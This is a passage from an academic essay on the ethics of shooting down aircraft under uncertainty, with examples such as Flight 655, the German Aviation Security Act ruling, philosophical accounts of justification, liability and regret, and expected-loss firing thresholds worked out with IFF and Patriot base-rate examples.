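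*Justification and Excuse, Wrongdoing and Culpability* (Hurd, 1999) disputes the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt's view that an act is justified if it is "warranted", meaning that the person had good reasons for it at the time. On Greenawalt's view, a woman who reasonably believes that the man circling her house means to kill her, and that she can only stop him by shooting, is justified in shooting him, even if he is actually there to read the meter. Hurd argues that an act is justified if and only if the best moral theory permits it, and that the person's beliefs affect only how culpable they are.

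Applied to air defence, their accounts give these results:

| | Greenawalt | Fletcher | Hurd |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bomber, and strong evidence of an attack | Justified | Justified | Justified |
| A bomber that the crew took to be an airliner | Not justified | Not justified | Justified, though culpable |
| An airliner, but strong evidence of an attack | Justified | Excused | Excused |
| An airliner, and poor evidence of an attack | Neither | Neither | Neither |

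Jackson's doctor poses a problem for Hurd's account. If the best moral theory requires people to produce the best result, the doctor who prescribes drug A acts wrongly, because drug A never produces it. Hurd also counts people as culpable when they know that they will do something wrongful. The doctor knows this about drug A, so she would be to blame for making the only sensible choice. Hurd could avoid this conclusion by adopting a moral theory that forbids killing without demanding the best result, since drug A kills nobody. But a doctor who gambled on drug B and happened to pick the cure would not have killed anyone either, so her act would be just as justified.

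In *Justifications and Excuses* (2004), Marcia Baron asks whether someone who acts on a reasonable but mistaken belief is justified or only excused, and finds that part of the disagreement is about whether justification concerns agents or actions. Baron thinks mainly of the agent. It seems possible to say both that the crew were justified in firing and that shooting down the plane was a terrible wrong to the people in it. Fletcher would object that this leaves open the practical question of what anyone else may do about the missile.

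### Who may resist the shooter

Fletcher points out that Western legal systems generally permit self-defence only against unlawful force. A suspect may not fight off a police officer making a valid arrest, but anyone may fight off an insane attacker. *Excuse* applies the same test to prisoners who escape from dire conditions. If the guards have a right to stop them, the prisoners can have at most an excuse. This argument relies on what Fletcher calls the incompatibility thesis, that the two sides in a conflict cannot both be justified.

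Suppose the crew of a nearby warship has spoken to the airliner's pilots and knows that the plane is civilian, but cannot reach the missile battery by radio. The crew can prevent a second launch only by firing on the control station and killing the three operators inside. If the plane carries 200 passengers, the number of lives saved might be enough on its own to justify that. If it carries only three people, the choice is much closer, but the crew still seems to have a stronger case for protecting the plane, because the people in it threaten nobody and the operators are about to kill them.

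Philosophers discuss this in terms of liability. In Jeff McMahan's *The basis of moral liability to defensive killing*, people are liable to be killed when, because of something they have done, killing them would not wrong them or violate their rights. The passengers are plainly not liable, but the operators might be, even if they are not to blame.

McMahan's example is a careful driver whose well-maintained car veers towards a pedestrian in a freak accident. He argues in *Killing in War* that the pedestrian may destroy the car, because the driver knew that driving carries a small risk to others and chose to drive without a moral reason. A battery crew that fires takes a much larger risk with other people's lives. But a crew guarding a port does have a moral reason to be there, so his argument applies less clearly to them, much as it does to an ambulance driver.

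Jonathan Quong, another philosopher of self-defence, disagrees about the driver but would probably reach the same result about the crew. In *The Morality of Defensive Force*, he describes a householder who lunges with a knife at a stranger at his door because he has good reason to think the man is an escaped killer. The stranger is the killer's innocent twin. Quong holds that the householder is liable to defensive force because his attack was permissible on the evidence only if he assumed that the twin had lost his right not to be attacked. The driver makes no such assumption about anyone. By this reasoning, the frigate that hits a fishing boat while turning resembles the driver, and the battery that shoots down a charter plane resembles the householder. This difference, which a count of expected deaths leaves out, is another reason to try the middle option.

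If the passengers' defenders may use force against the battery, that shows the crew had no justification only if the incompatibility thesis is true. Greenawalt gives cases against the thesis in which the two sides know different things. In one, the meter reader may shoot back at the woman. In another, a passer-by tries to rescue a teenager from two men beating him, without knowing that they are undercover police making a lawful arrest. The police may resist the rescue, although the passer-by had good reasons to attempt it.

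The warship and the battery also have different evidence. If the warship had not spoken to the pilots and knew only what the battery knew, it would not be justified in firing on the control station. Hurd makes the related point that a prison guard would have a much weaker case for stopping an escaping prisoner if he knew the prisoner was leaving only long enough to save his life. The right to resist is good evidence that the passengers kept their rights, but it does not show whether the crew decided badly given what they knew.

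### How much evidence is enough

Criminal courts convict only on proof beyond reasonable doubt. Lazar (2018), in *In dubious battle*, argues that applying the same standard to killing faces insurmountable obstacles, and that deontologists have better prospects if they fit their theory into decision theory. One difficulty with a fixed standard of proof is that it ignores the stakes. If a crew is 90% sure that a track is hostile, it still matters whether a harmless aircraft would carry two people or 200, and whether a hostile one would hit an empty pier or a hospital. A court can also release a defendant whose guilt remains uncertain, usually without putting anyone in immediate danger, but if a crew holds fire, people may die within a minute.

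One problem with simply balancing expected deaths is that it can favour shooting down an aircraft that is almost certainly full of passengers. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the track is an attacker that would kill 10,000 people, and a 95% chance that it is an airliner with 200 people aboard. The expected number of deaths is 500 from holding fire and 190 from firing, so the balance favours firing.

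Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, makes this objection to what he calls the Balancing Approach, which he says leading states and scholars have embraced. He argues that it ignores the moral differences between killing people and letting them die, and between killing civilians intentionally and unintentionally. He proposes instead that, at a minimum, soldiers may not intentionally kill anyone they believe to be a civilian or do not reasonably believe to be a combatant. No crew could meet that condition at 5%.

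Some people will think the crew should fire anyway because 10,000 lives are at stake. McMahan allows that killing innocent people to avert a disaster may be justifiable, although it would wrong them. But an officer who relied on that argument could no longer say that he had mistaken the aircraft for an enemy. He would have to defend killing people who were probably innocent to avert a disaster that probably was not coming, which is a much harder case to make.

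Above Haque's minimum, the certainty soldiers need before firing depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. They need more certainty because firing would kill people, whereas holding fire would let people die. Suppose the frigate's crew has no time left to manoeuvre and the probability of an attack is now 90%. Firing carries 20 expected deaths among passengers, and holding fire carries 36 among sailors, so a plain count favours firing. If each death the crew would cause counts twice as much as a death they would fail to prevent, firing counts as 40 deaths and they should hold fire. The argument does not set the weight at two, but even a modest weight can reverse the decision.

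Kimberly Ferzan's reply to Haque, *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019), would leave out the extra weight for the difference between killing and letting die. Ferzan replaces reasonable belief with a preponderance of the evidence, partly because relying on what soldiers believe causes problems. She argues that adding the extra weight above that level counts the same consideration twice. Even if it does not, she thinks the difference should count for little when combatants owe special duties to one another. On her view, the frigate's crew could probably fire at 90%.

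The charge of double counting is fair if the minimum was already high enough to reflect how grave it is to kill the wrong people. A bare preponderance does not seem high enough, because on its own it would let a crew fire when the odds of killing 200 passengers were almost even. Haque's extra weight is therefore easier to defend here, although it is hard to say how large it should be.

The certainty required also differs between air defence and AI-assisted target selection. Haque argues that, except in rare cases, soldiers may carry out a targeted killing of people who pose no immediate threat only if they have conclusive reason to believe that those people are combatants. Suppose that a decision-support system proposes a strike on a man asleep at home and gives a 90% probability that he is a fighter. Analysts can usually watch him for another day without putting anyone in immediate danger.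 A 90% probability would therefore fall well short of justifying the strike, though it might be enough to justify firing on an aircraft approaching a port.

### The crew's own survival

The 36 expected deaths from holding fire were all among sailors, and one might doubt that sailors' deaths should count as much as passengers'. Sailors have usually accepted some risk as part of their work, and they have weapons and armour. The passengers have neither and don't know that anyone is aiming at them.

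Haque allows soldiers to consider their own safety, but they must take as much risk as they need to reach the required certainty. Beyond that, they must take further precautions unless doing so would increase the risk to themselves substantially more than it would reduce the risk to civilians. If one more warning would reduce expected passenger deaths by ten and raise expected crew deaths by four, the crew must send it. They would probably have to send it even if expected crew deaths rose by eleven, since eleven is not substantially more than ten. They could skip it if it would reduce expected passenger deaths by one and raise expected crew deaths by fifteen.

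Haque's standard is demanding because it requires soldiers to hold their fire if they cannot reach the required certainty or will not accept the required risk. American captains in the Gulf had orders stating that the Navy did not intend to absorb a first attack, but a captain who followed Haque's standard would sometimes have to absorb one.

Ferzan's point about special duties counts against this. The officer who turns the key is protecting the rest of the crew as well as himself, and they rely on him to do so. That is a reason to give their lives serious weight, but it is less clear why it should reduce what he owes to the people in the aircraft, who are not part of any agreement among the crew.

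Whether firing is justified also depends on what the battery protects. If a missile would land on a town, the people there have accepted no more risk than the passengers have, so a crew can count their lives in full. If the missile would hit only an unattended launcher, firing protects equipment, and there are no lives to weigh against the passengers'. Armed forces that move operators away from their launchers lose part of the usual argument for firing early, because they have fewer of their own people to protect.

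### What the victims are owed

Suppose that the crew waited as long as they should have, had enough evidence and shot down an airliner by mistake. McMahan's position allows that the crew still wronged the passengers, since he thinks that a killing can be justified and still wrong its victim. Greenawalt gives an example in which police arrest an innocent woman, Megan, on powerful but misleading evidence. The officer is justified in arresting her, although she has a right not to be arrested. Her case is milder than the passengers' because a court can still release her.

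In *The morality of defensive harm*, Quong argues that our rights against harm depend on what we can reasonably demand of others, and he rejects the view that whether someone infringes our rights depends only on what in fact happens. If the passengers cannot reasonably demand that a crew with excellent evidence hold its fire, perhaps they never had a right that it do so, and therefore have no complaint. Philosophers have raised the same objection about the innocent twin.

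Quong answers that whether people have forfeited a right depends on what they did, because otherwise they would have too little control over whether they forfeit it. An airliner's passengers, for example, cannot check the transponder or hear the radio. His critics reply that people want control over their lives more than over their rights, and that having fewer rights also gives them less control. They may have found an inconsistency in Quong's theory, but the conclusion that the passengers had no right, and that their deaths were only bad luck, is harder to believe than the claim that a reasonable crew wronged them. Lazar's *Risky Killing* (2017) adds that the risk of killing someone who is not liable affects how wrong the killing is, as well as how much we should blame the killer.

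One of these disputes matters to the decision itself if it would lead two officers looking at the same screen to act differently. An officer who goes by evidence will check the altitude when one who trusts his first impression will not. At 90%, an officer who gives extra weight to killing may hold fire when another would launch. Officers who count the crew's lives differently may also disagree about sending one more warning. These disputes can change whether the airliner survives, and armed forces have to settle them before they write rules of engagement or enter criteria into an automatic system.

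Two officers who disagree only about whether a reasonable mistake is justified or excused will act the same way, because neither will know it was a mistake until afterwards. The same is true if they disagree about whether the passengers were wronged. The crew of the warship who know the truth are an exception, since they have to decide whether they may use force against the battery. For everyone else, these questions affect whether the families are entitled to an apology, an explanation and compensation. A government can owe all of that without finding that its captain decided badly. The United States cleared the captain of the Vincennes and also offered compensation. His critics can dispute the decision to clear him, but it was consistent with offering compensation.

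## What regret can and cannot judge

People use "regret" for several attitudes, and only some of them imply that anyone did wrong, so the United States could regret the deaths on Flight 655 and still stand by the captain of the Vincennes. Anyone who judges a shooting by whether we regret it has to say which attitude they mean.

### Kinds of regret

After a crew shoots down a charter plane with a dead radio, the officer who launched the missile, the operator beside him and a stranger who reads about it the next day can all wish that the plane had landed safely. This is outcome regret, the wish that things had turned out differently, whoever acted. People can feel it even when no one acted, as with an earthquake.

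The officer will probably feel something more. The philosopher Bernard Williams called it agent-regret, and gave the example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (Sussman, 2014) specifies that the driver was sober, attentive and travelling at a safe speed. A passenger in the cab may be just as horrified, but only the driver has killed a child, and he may want to do something for the family. Williams suggested asking whether the driver would be satisfied if an insurer paid the family instead. If so, he was only concerned about who should bear the cost, but if he still wants to make amends himself, he feels agent-regret.

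The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* attributes a blameless driver's agent-regret to doubt, since drivers can almost never be sure they did everything they could. He might have driven a little more slowly or had his brakes checked more recently, so it is rational for him to wonder. But a missile battery may keep recordings that settle such doubts. Suppose reviewers replay them and find nothing the officer should have done differently. If doubt were the whole explanation, he could now stop feeling agent-regret. Yet his colleagues would probably think it strange if he went home untroubled, which suggests that some of his regret is simply about having killed those people.

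Remorse, by contrast, includes the belief that one did wrong. An operator who saw that the plane was climbing and said nothing has reason for remorse even if the missile misses.

A permissible choice can also leave a moral remainder, an obligation that remains even though the person had good reason not to meet it. Suppose a battery has one interceptor left and two missiles are heading for two villages of the same size. The officer saves one village, and people die in the other. He made no mistake and would not choose differently, but he still failed to protect people who relied on him. In "Ethical Consistency", Williams compared such conflicts with conflicts between beliefs. When two beliefs conflict, we drop the one we discover is false, but acting on one of two conflicting obligations does not show that the other was never real.

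The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that such dilemmas do not show that our principles are inconsistent, because in some possible circumstances we could follow them all. With a second interceptor, the officer could have protected both villages. She concluded that people ought to arrange their lives and institutions so that these conflicts arise less often.

| Attitude | Who can have it | Does it imply wrongdoing? |
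|---|---|---|
| Outcome regret | Anyone who knows what happened | No |
| Agent-regret | The person who caused the harm | No |
| Remorse | Someone who believes they did wrong | Yes |
| Regret over a moral remainder | Someone who had to leave one obligation unmet | No |

Decision theorists also use "regret" to mean a calculated quantity rather than a feeling. They take the loss from the chosen act and subtract the loss from the act that would have been best given the true facts.

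### Blaming the result and blaming the decision

Psychologists have drawn a similar distinction. *Regret in Decision Making* (Connolly and Zeelenberg, 2002) proposed decision justification theory, which divides regret into a component that comes from comparing the outcome with a better one and a component of self-blame for having chosen badly.

A crew that makes every check and still hits an airliner would strongly regret the outcome but have little reason to blame itself. A crew that fires without sending a query should blame itself for that decision, even if it happens to hit a bomber and has nothing to regret in the outcome. If it had hit an airliner instead, it would have reason for both regret and self-blame.

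Some evidence suggests that people can be distressed by a bad outcome without blaming themselves, contrary to the common view that such distress depends on self-blame. The evidence comes from five experiments in *Regret and Responsibility in the Evaluation of Decision Outcomes*, by Connolly, Ordóñez and Coughlan, about imaginary people who had identical gains or losses, some through their own choice and others not.

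Self-blame may not reveal which decisions were bad. *The impact of doubt on the experience of regret* (van de Calseyde, Zeelenberg and Evers, 2018) reports six sets of studies and two pilots, with 2,268 participants in total. People who began to doubt a decision after making it, but before learning the result, regretted it more when it turned out badly. The doubt increased their self-blame. Under a rival theory, they should have felt less regret, because people who already have doubts should be less surprised by bad news. Doubt before the decision had no detectable effect.

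Suppose two officers fire on the same evidence, and only one has second thoughts while the missile is in the air. If both hit airliners, the one with doubts will probably blame himself more, although his decision was no worse. The research participants were recalling choices from their own lives or responding to scenarios, among other tasks, so the effect may be different in a missile crew. But a reviewer who judged the officers by how guilty they felt could easily be harder on the more thoughtful one.

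### The argument that only regret is left

So far, regret looks like a poor substitute for examining the decision. But someone could reply that decisions made in seconds leave nothing else to go on:

1. A decision to kill is justified only if a rule permits it and the person deciding can tell that the rule's conditions are met.
2. With seconds left and conflicting data, nobody can tell whether the conditions are met.
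3. Nobody can therefore justify a decision to fire in those circumstances.
4. People still have to judge the decision, and all they can do is wait for the facts and ask whether they regret it.

This is a reconstruction, and none of its nearest sources defends all of it. Williams came closest to the conclusion. He imagined a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint on a South Sea island. Gauguin cannot know beforehand whether he will become a great painter. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williams held that "the only thing that will justify his choice will be success itself".

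Williams held that Gauguin would be unjustified only if he reached the island and turned out to be a poor painter. If an injury on the way ended his painting, the project would have failed through luck extrinsic to it, and he would be neither justified nor unjustified. In air defence, an interceptor breaking up in flight would be extrinsic bad luck, since it has no bearing on whether the target was hostile. If the interceptor worked and the target was an airliner, the crew would have failed in the more important way, by misjudging the target.

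The comparison fails because Gauguin faced a different kind of decision. If he succeeds, his choice will give his later life much of its meaning, so he cannot regret it in the deepest way. Williams thought that people judge more ordinary, recurring decisions mainly by how well they deliberated, since they will face similar choices again. Air defence crews judge unidentified tracks all the time and train to do it the same way each time. Williams was also discussing whether Gauguin's choice was rational, and allowed that Gauguin's family might still have a justified complaint.

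Even Gauguin may not have needed to succeed to be justified in leaving. The encyclopedia's objection is that we can ask what he knew at the time. He may have had evidence of his talent and reasons to think the island would help. He may later cite the outcome to justify himself, but it does not follow that the outcome determined whether he was justified.

In *Political Action* (1973), the political theorist Michael Walzer gave a different reason for thinking that a rule cannot settle the matter. He was writing about "dirty hands", a term he adapted from Jean-Paul Sartre. In his view, a leader who orders the torture of a prisoner to find hidden bombs may do what he ought to do and still be guilty of a serious wrong. Walzer began with a dispute about whether anyone can face a choice between two wrongs. The philosopher Thomas Nagel had suggested, with some worry, that people do when they must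 choose between an important principle and preventing a disaster. Richard Brandt replied that this could not happen, because there were guidelines to follow and calculations to make.

*The Problem of Dirty Hands*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that in this tradition people who do what is necessary should still accept the guilt. But Walzer's leader knows that he is having a prisoner tortured, so he knowingly breaks a principle, while a crew that hits a charter plane because they believe it is a bomber has made a mistake about the facts. Walzer also thought that the leader could be right to act, so the decision can be defended before anyone knows the result. He gives us a reason to keep guilt alongside justification, but not to replace justification with regret.

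A closer case would be a minister who orders fighters to shoot down a hijacked airliner, knowing it is full of passengers. Germany passed a law permitting this.

### A German law for shooting down hijacked airliners

On 5 January 2003, an armed man hijacked a light aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. Police evacuated the high-rises while two fighter jets and a helicopter followed him. About half an hour later it became clear that he was a confused man acting alone. After the authorities met his demands, he landed and did not resist arrest.

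Germany passed an Aviation Security Act partly in response to this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001. The act took its final form in January 2005. Fighters first had to observe the aircraft and try to warn and redirect it. They could then force it to land, threaten force or fire warning shots. If nothing else would work, the defence minister could order them to shoot it down, but only if the circumstances made it necessary to assume that someone meant to use the aircraft to kill people.

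Six people who often flew challenged this power, and the Federal Constitutional Court, in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, declared it void, mainly because it violated human dignity. The passengers and crew could do nothing to escape, and the state would be killing them as a means of saving others. The court rejected the argument that killing them was justified because they would die soon anyway, since the constitution protects a life however little of it remains. It also called the idea that people who board an aircraft consent to the state shooting it down if it is hijacked "an entirely preposterous fiction".

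The judges also considered how little the minister would know. A pilots' association told them that interceptors can get only so close to a suspect aircraft, and that the hijackers' aims would generally remain speculation until the end. It feared that ministers would give the order too early and on uncertain facts. A cabin crew organisation explained that information would have to pass from the cabin to the cockpit and then to the ground, while the situation on board could change within seconds. It said that people deciding "under extreme time pressure" would find it virtually impossible to tell reliably whether the law's conditions were met. The court found these accounts plausible and concluded that the necessary facts could not always be established with enough certainty.

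This strongly supports the claim that people in a hurry often cannot tell whether a rule applies. But the judges examined the rule before anyone had shot anything down, and decided that parliament could not adopt it. They did not conclude that everyone must wait to see whether they regret the shooting. Uncertainty strengthened the case against the law, but the passengers' dignity would have counted against it even if the facts had been clear.

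Nor did the court think that uncertainty rules out every law of this kind. It saw no problem of human dignity in shooting down an unmanned aircraft, or one with only attackers on board. If the people in control turn out to be harmless, it reasoned, they can show this by turning away or landing when the fighters warn them, so the remaining uncertainty is their responsibility. (It still struck down the whole provision, since the federal legislature had no power to enact it.)

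That reasoning is less convincing for a battery with sixty seconds to decide and no fighters nearby. The pilots of Flight 655 probably did not know that the Vincennes was talking to them, so they had no real chance to show that they were harmless. The court's ruling also concerned policing outside war, so it does not directly decide what a crew may do in an armed conflict.

The court also held that urgency could not justify bypassing the procedure the constitution required. In an emergency affecting several German states, the constitution gave the decision to deploy the armed forces to the whole federal government, but the Act let the defence minister decide, in consultation with the interior minister, if the government could not meet in time. The court reasoned that if there was usually too little time for the required procedure, the state generally could not take such measures in the way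 the constitution demanded.

Germany has since loosened its rules for drones. On 26 February 2026 the Bundestag voted to give the military broader powers to shoot them down, according to Reuters' *Germany expands military powers to fight drones* (2026). The German Federal Government's *Strengthening drone defence* explains that the decision to deploy the armed forces moves from the minister personally to the ministry, which can delegate it and no longer has to consult the interior ministry. Armed force remains a last resort. This fits the court's view that an unmanned aircraft raises no problem of dignity, but whoever fires still needs good evidence that nobody is on board.

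### Writing rules that a crew can apply

Suppose the rule for the port battery permits fire on an aircraft that has not responded to the IFF query or two warnings, is outside every air corridor and is descending towards the port from less than 8 kilometres away. The crew can check each condition on their equipment. They cannot tell whether the aircraft is hostile, but the rule does not require them to.

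The regret-only argument gets much of its force from not specifying what a crew must know for its decision to be justified. It is reasonable to require that a crew can tell whether a rule applies, and crews often cannot tell whether an aircraft is hostile. But these claims exclude a justification only if the rule has to mention hostility itself, and the argument gives no reason to think it does. If justification required certainty about the facts, surgeons and judges could rarely justify their decisions either, even with weeks to think.

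Conflicting data make the problem harder, but a rule can cover them too. When an operator on the Vincennes picked up a military code that the main computer had not recorded, a rule could have required the crew to trust the main computer or take another reading before firing. A crew that still cannot resolve the conflict at the last useful moment knows this, so the rule can specify what to do then. People under stress sometimes fail to notice a conflict, but in that case they have misapplied the rule rather than lacked one.

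A rule can be easy to apply and still be bad. A rule to fire on anything that stays silent for ten seconds would be clear, but it would kill many innocent people. Someone has to show that a rule's conditions are strong enough evidence to justify the harm it permits. A crew cannot do this in a minute, but the people who write the rules can take months. The German court heard from fighter pilots and air traffic controllers in November 2005 and ruled the following February on a decision that a minister might have had to make within hours.

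When an aircraft behaves in a way that no planner considered, the officer has to work out what the purpose of the rules implies, and reviewers should expect less precision from him. They can still ask whether his decision was reasonable given the evidence he had.

The argument's final step is also a problem because, even if the crew could not justify their decision at the time, other people might be able to assess it later without asking whether the crew regret it. Fogarty's investigators did this by using the Vincennes's data tapes as evidence.

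### Luck, and whose regret counts

Nagel begins *Moral Luck* with Immanuel Kant's view that luck should affect neither our moral judgement of a person nor the person's judgement of himself. Nagel thought that we find this view plausible but do not live by it. The usual example is two drunk drivers who take the same risk, one of whom hits and kills a child in the road. We tend to condemn that driver more severely, although the only difference was where the child happened to be. Nagel called it moral luck when we judge someone for something that depends on factors beyond his control.

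Missile crews can have this kind of luck too. Suppose a careful crew fires only when the evidence makes it 95% likely that the target is hostile. A reckless crew fires on any unidentified aircraft, and 60% of those in its area are hostile. If each fires once, and the results are independent, these are the possibilities:

| | Reckless crew hits an enemy | Reckless crew hits an innocent aircraft |
|---|---|---|
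| **Careful crew hits an enemy** | 57% | 38% |
| **Careful crew hits an innocent aircraft** | 3% | 2% |

After one engagement each, a judge who knows only the results will rank the careful crew higher 38% of the time and the reckless crew higher 3% of the time. In the other 59% of cases, both crews get the same result. More results would help, since after 100 engagements each, the careful crew would on average have hit five innocent aircraft and the reckless crew 40. But crews seldom fire on unidentified aircraft, and nobody should wait for dozens of disasters to find out which crew is reckless. Even over three engagements, the reckless crew has about a 22% chance of making no mistake. Examining how each crew decides would reveal the difference after a single engagement, or in a training exercise before the first.

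Regret also depends on who is looking back. When a crew shoots down an actual bomber, the pilot's parents wish the crew had missed. Their grief is real, but we would not normally conclude from it that the crew decided badly, because we already believe the crew was entitled to stop an attack. Regret therefore cannot replace a view about which killings are permissible, because we need that view to decide whose regret counts.

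### What rules can hide, and what regret is for

Defenders of regret can reply that rules make killing too comfortable. An officer who can say that all the conditions were met may stop thinking about the people in the plane, and a ministry can end an inquiry by saying the same. After the drone strike at Port Shuaiba, investigators told bereaved families that the Army had made "every effort". Even if that were true, it would be a poor answer to a widow asking why her husband had been there. When a system operates in automatic mode, there may be nobody to feel agent-regret.

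The German judges objected to parliament declaring in advance that killing innocent passengers was lawful, but they left open how criminal law should treat a minister who gave the order anyway. Such a minister might have to act without permission and answer for it afterwards, like Walzer's leader. This possibility is probably the best argument for refusing to write a rule. But even here, a criminal court would ask what the minister knew and what the law required, and could not convict or acquit him on regret alone.

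For most air defence decisions, having no rule would be worse, because crews would still fire, but with less guidance and consistency. We can deal with the danger of complacency more directly by refusing to treat "the crew followed the rules" as the end of the matter, since the families of those killed may have questions about more than the crew's conduct.

Outcome regret is enough reason to acknowledge what happened. A government can publish who died and whose missile killed them before deciding whether anyone was at fault. Delaying this acknowledgment is harder to defend than delaying a disciplinary case, because there may be little left to investigate once the wreckage has been identified.

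An apology requires more care, since it can express either agent-regret or remorse, and families can reasonably ask which the government means. A government that has cleared the crew can say "We killed your son, and we are sorry" without contradicting itself. It can say "We were wrong to fire" only if it means that the rules were wrong and the crew followed them in good faith.

Compensation is part of repair, but Williams's insurance test suggests why it may not be enough. If an anonymous fund pays the families and no one who took part in the killing ever contacts them, the payment covers only their financial loss. It may matter more to the families that someone recovers the bodies, explains the last few minutes or meets them.

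Regret can also help people learn if they treat it as a reason to re-examine a decision. Some evidence suggests that thinking about regret beforehand improves the reasons people act on. *Regret Aversion and Reason-Based Choice* reports that drawing attention to regret eliminated the decoy effect, in which adding an unattractive option changes how people choose between the others. The reminder also made people more likely to choose by the most important attribute, a more acceptable basis for a choice. Whether this would work in a control station is unknown, but trainers could easily ask officers during exercises what they would say to the passengers' families if the track proved to be an airliner.

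A review that begins only when people regret the outcome will miss mistakes that happen to cause no harm. The second missile that the Gettysburg fired hit nobody, but the decision to launch it deserved as much study as the decision to launch the first.

Armed forces can also learn the wrong lesson from regret. After the attack on the Stark, revised rules reminded captains that they need not wait for an attacker to shoot first. That change may not have caused the loss of Flight 655, since the earlier rules already let captains defend their ships. But regret naturally pushes armed forces to fire sooner after a missed threat and to wait longer after a false engagement. The most recent disaster is a good reason to reconsider a rule, but it does not show how much to change it, because the new rule may endanger different people from those who were just killed.

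## Setting a firing threshold in advance

Planners have to decide how sure a crew should be that a target is hostile before firing. They can work this out in advance from the number of people each kind of error would kill. The result is a firing threshold, the probability of hostility above which a rule permits or orders firing.

### The expected-loss rule

Let F be the loss from a false engagement, and H the expected loss from holding fire against a hostile aircraft. Count both in lives, leave out the attackers', and assume that an interceptor always stops its target. Let p be the probability that the aircraft is hostile. A crew that fires loses nothing if the aircraft is hostile and F if it is not, so the expected loss from firing is (1 − p) × F. The expected loss from holding fire is p × H. Firing is better when

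(1 − p) × F < p × H

which rearranges to

p > F ÷ (F + H)

Suppose a ship's crew detects an aircraft that is either an airliner with 290 people aboard or an attacker that would kill 60 sailors on average. To minimize expected deaths, the crew should fire only if the probability that the aircraft is an attacker exceeds 290 ÷ 350, or 0.829. At a probability of 0.80, firing would cause 58 expected deaths and holding fire would cause 48, so the crew should hold. At 0.85, the figures are 43.5 and 51, so it should fire.

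Doctors use a rule of the same form to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains that Pauker and Kassirer's original model recommends treatment when the probability of disease exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the benefit to a patient who has the disease and H here is the harm to one who does not. The model assumes that no further test is available. It also requires the probability and the losses to be independent, because otherwise the doctor counts the probability twice. A naval planner could easily make the same mistake. Suppose one track in 100 is hostile and holding fire loses an average of 0.6 sailors' lives per unidentified track. A planner who used 0.6 as the loss from holding fire would get a threshold of 0.998, which is too high because the 0.6 already includes the chance that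 the track is harmless.

The threshold does not depend on the interceptor being perfect, as long as it is equally likely to hit either aircraft. A missile that hits only 70% of the time saves fewer sailors but also kills fewer passengers, in the same proportion. An airliner is probably easier to hit, though. If the missile hit 95% of airliners and 70% of attackers, the threshold would rise to 0.868.

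### From a base rate to a probability

To compare a track with the threshold, the crew needs the probability that it is hostile. The calculation starts from the base rate, the share of hostile objects among all those the system will meet. If the base rate is 1 in 100, the starting odds are 1 to 99. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by how much more likely that evidence is from a hostile aircraft than from a harmless one. The threshold of 0.829 corresponds to odds of 290 to 60, or about 4.83 to 1. To reach it from the starting odds, the combined evidence must favour hostility by 4.83 × 99, or about 478 to 1.

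The threshold seems easy to reach with identification friend or foe (IFF) queries. Suppose that friendly aircraft, including airliners, answer 90% of queries, independently each time, and hostile ones never answer. A friendly aircraft then fails to answer three queries in a row only once in 1,000 cases, so three silences multiply the odds of hostility by 1,000. Starting odds of 1 to 99 become 1,000 to 99, which is a probability of 0.91, and the rule permits firing.

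But the independence assumption is doing nearly all the work. A transponder with a dead power supply will miss the second query for the same reason that it missed the first, and a fault in the ship's own receiver, like the IFF trouble on the Gettysburg, can silence every friend in the sky. Add a 1-in-20 chance of a fault that blocks every reply from a friendly aircraft. The chance that a friend stays silent three times is now

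0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001) = 0.051

so the three silences favour hostility by only about 20 to 1, and the probability is about 0.17.

| Unanswered queries | Probability of hostility if each failure is independent | Probability with a 1-in-20 chance of a lasting fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

Among 10,000 tracks, of which 100 are hostile, about 10 friendly aircraft would stay silent three times if failures were independent, and about 504 would with the fault. A crew that fires because it assumes independent failures, when the fault is in fact present, accepts 242 expected deaths to avoid 10.

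More queries cannot solve this, because the probability that the aircraft is hostile never rises above 0.17 however often the crew asks. For three silences alone to justify firing, the lasting fault would have to affect fewer than about 1 friendly aircraft in 900. Otherwise the crew needs a different kind of evidence that favours hostility by at least a further 24 to 1. Even that evidence may share a cause with the silence. An airliner with an electrical failure might lose its radio and transponder together and descend towards the nearest runway, which would look like three separate signs of an attack. People's reports can be correlated too, as the false reports aboard the Vincennes that the aircraft was descending may have been.

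*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) uses the term "incredible certitude" for an exact prediction that rests on unsupported assumptions. A display that showed only 0.91 here would be an example. It would be more honest to show the crew both 0.91 and 0.17, along with the assumption that separates them. Since only one figure passes the threshold, the crew would know that the choice depends on the transponder fault.

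### Nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights

The base rate can matter as much as the evidence. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined Patriot's performance in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board gave the ratio of sorties to missiles as 4,000 to 1, though it is closer to 4,600 to 1.

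If software recognised all nine missiles but mistook one in 1,000 friendly flights for a missile, it would raise 50 alarms, 41 of them false, so each alarm would have an 18% chance of being correct. If the enemy had instead launched 900 missiles into the same traffic, that chance would have been 96% with the same software and the same error rate.

Patriot units did much better than one error in 1,000. The board counted two incidents in which the units fired on coalition aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. But they engaged only nine missiles, so two of their eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft. There were also many more chances to make a mistake than there were flights. About 60 Patriot units were deployed, and the board estimated that the possible observations of friendly aircraft were "in the millions", so even very rare failures could kill someone.

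The count of nine includes only missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. According to *Patriot Hype Patriot Reality* (2003), an Army report documented 23 launches in all, which would lower the ratio to about 1,800 to 1. With the airliner example's threshold, the evidence would have to favour hostility by about 22,000 to 1 using nine missiles, or 8,600 to 1 using 23. On either count, a crew would need far better evidence than three unanswered queries.

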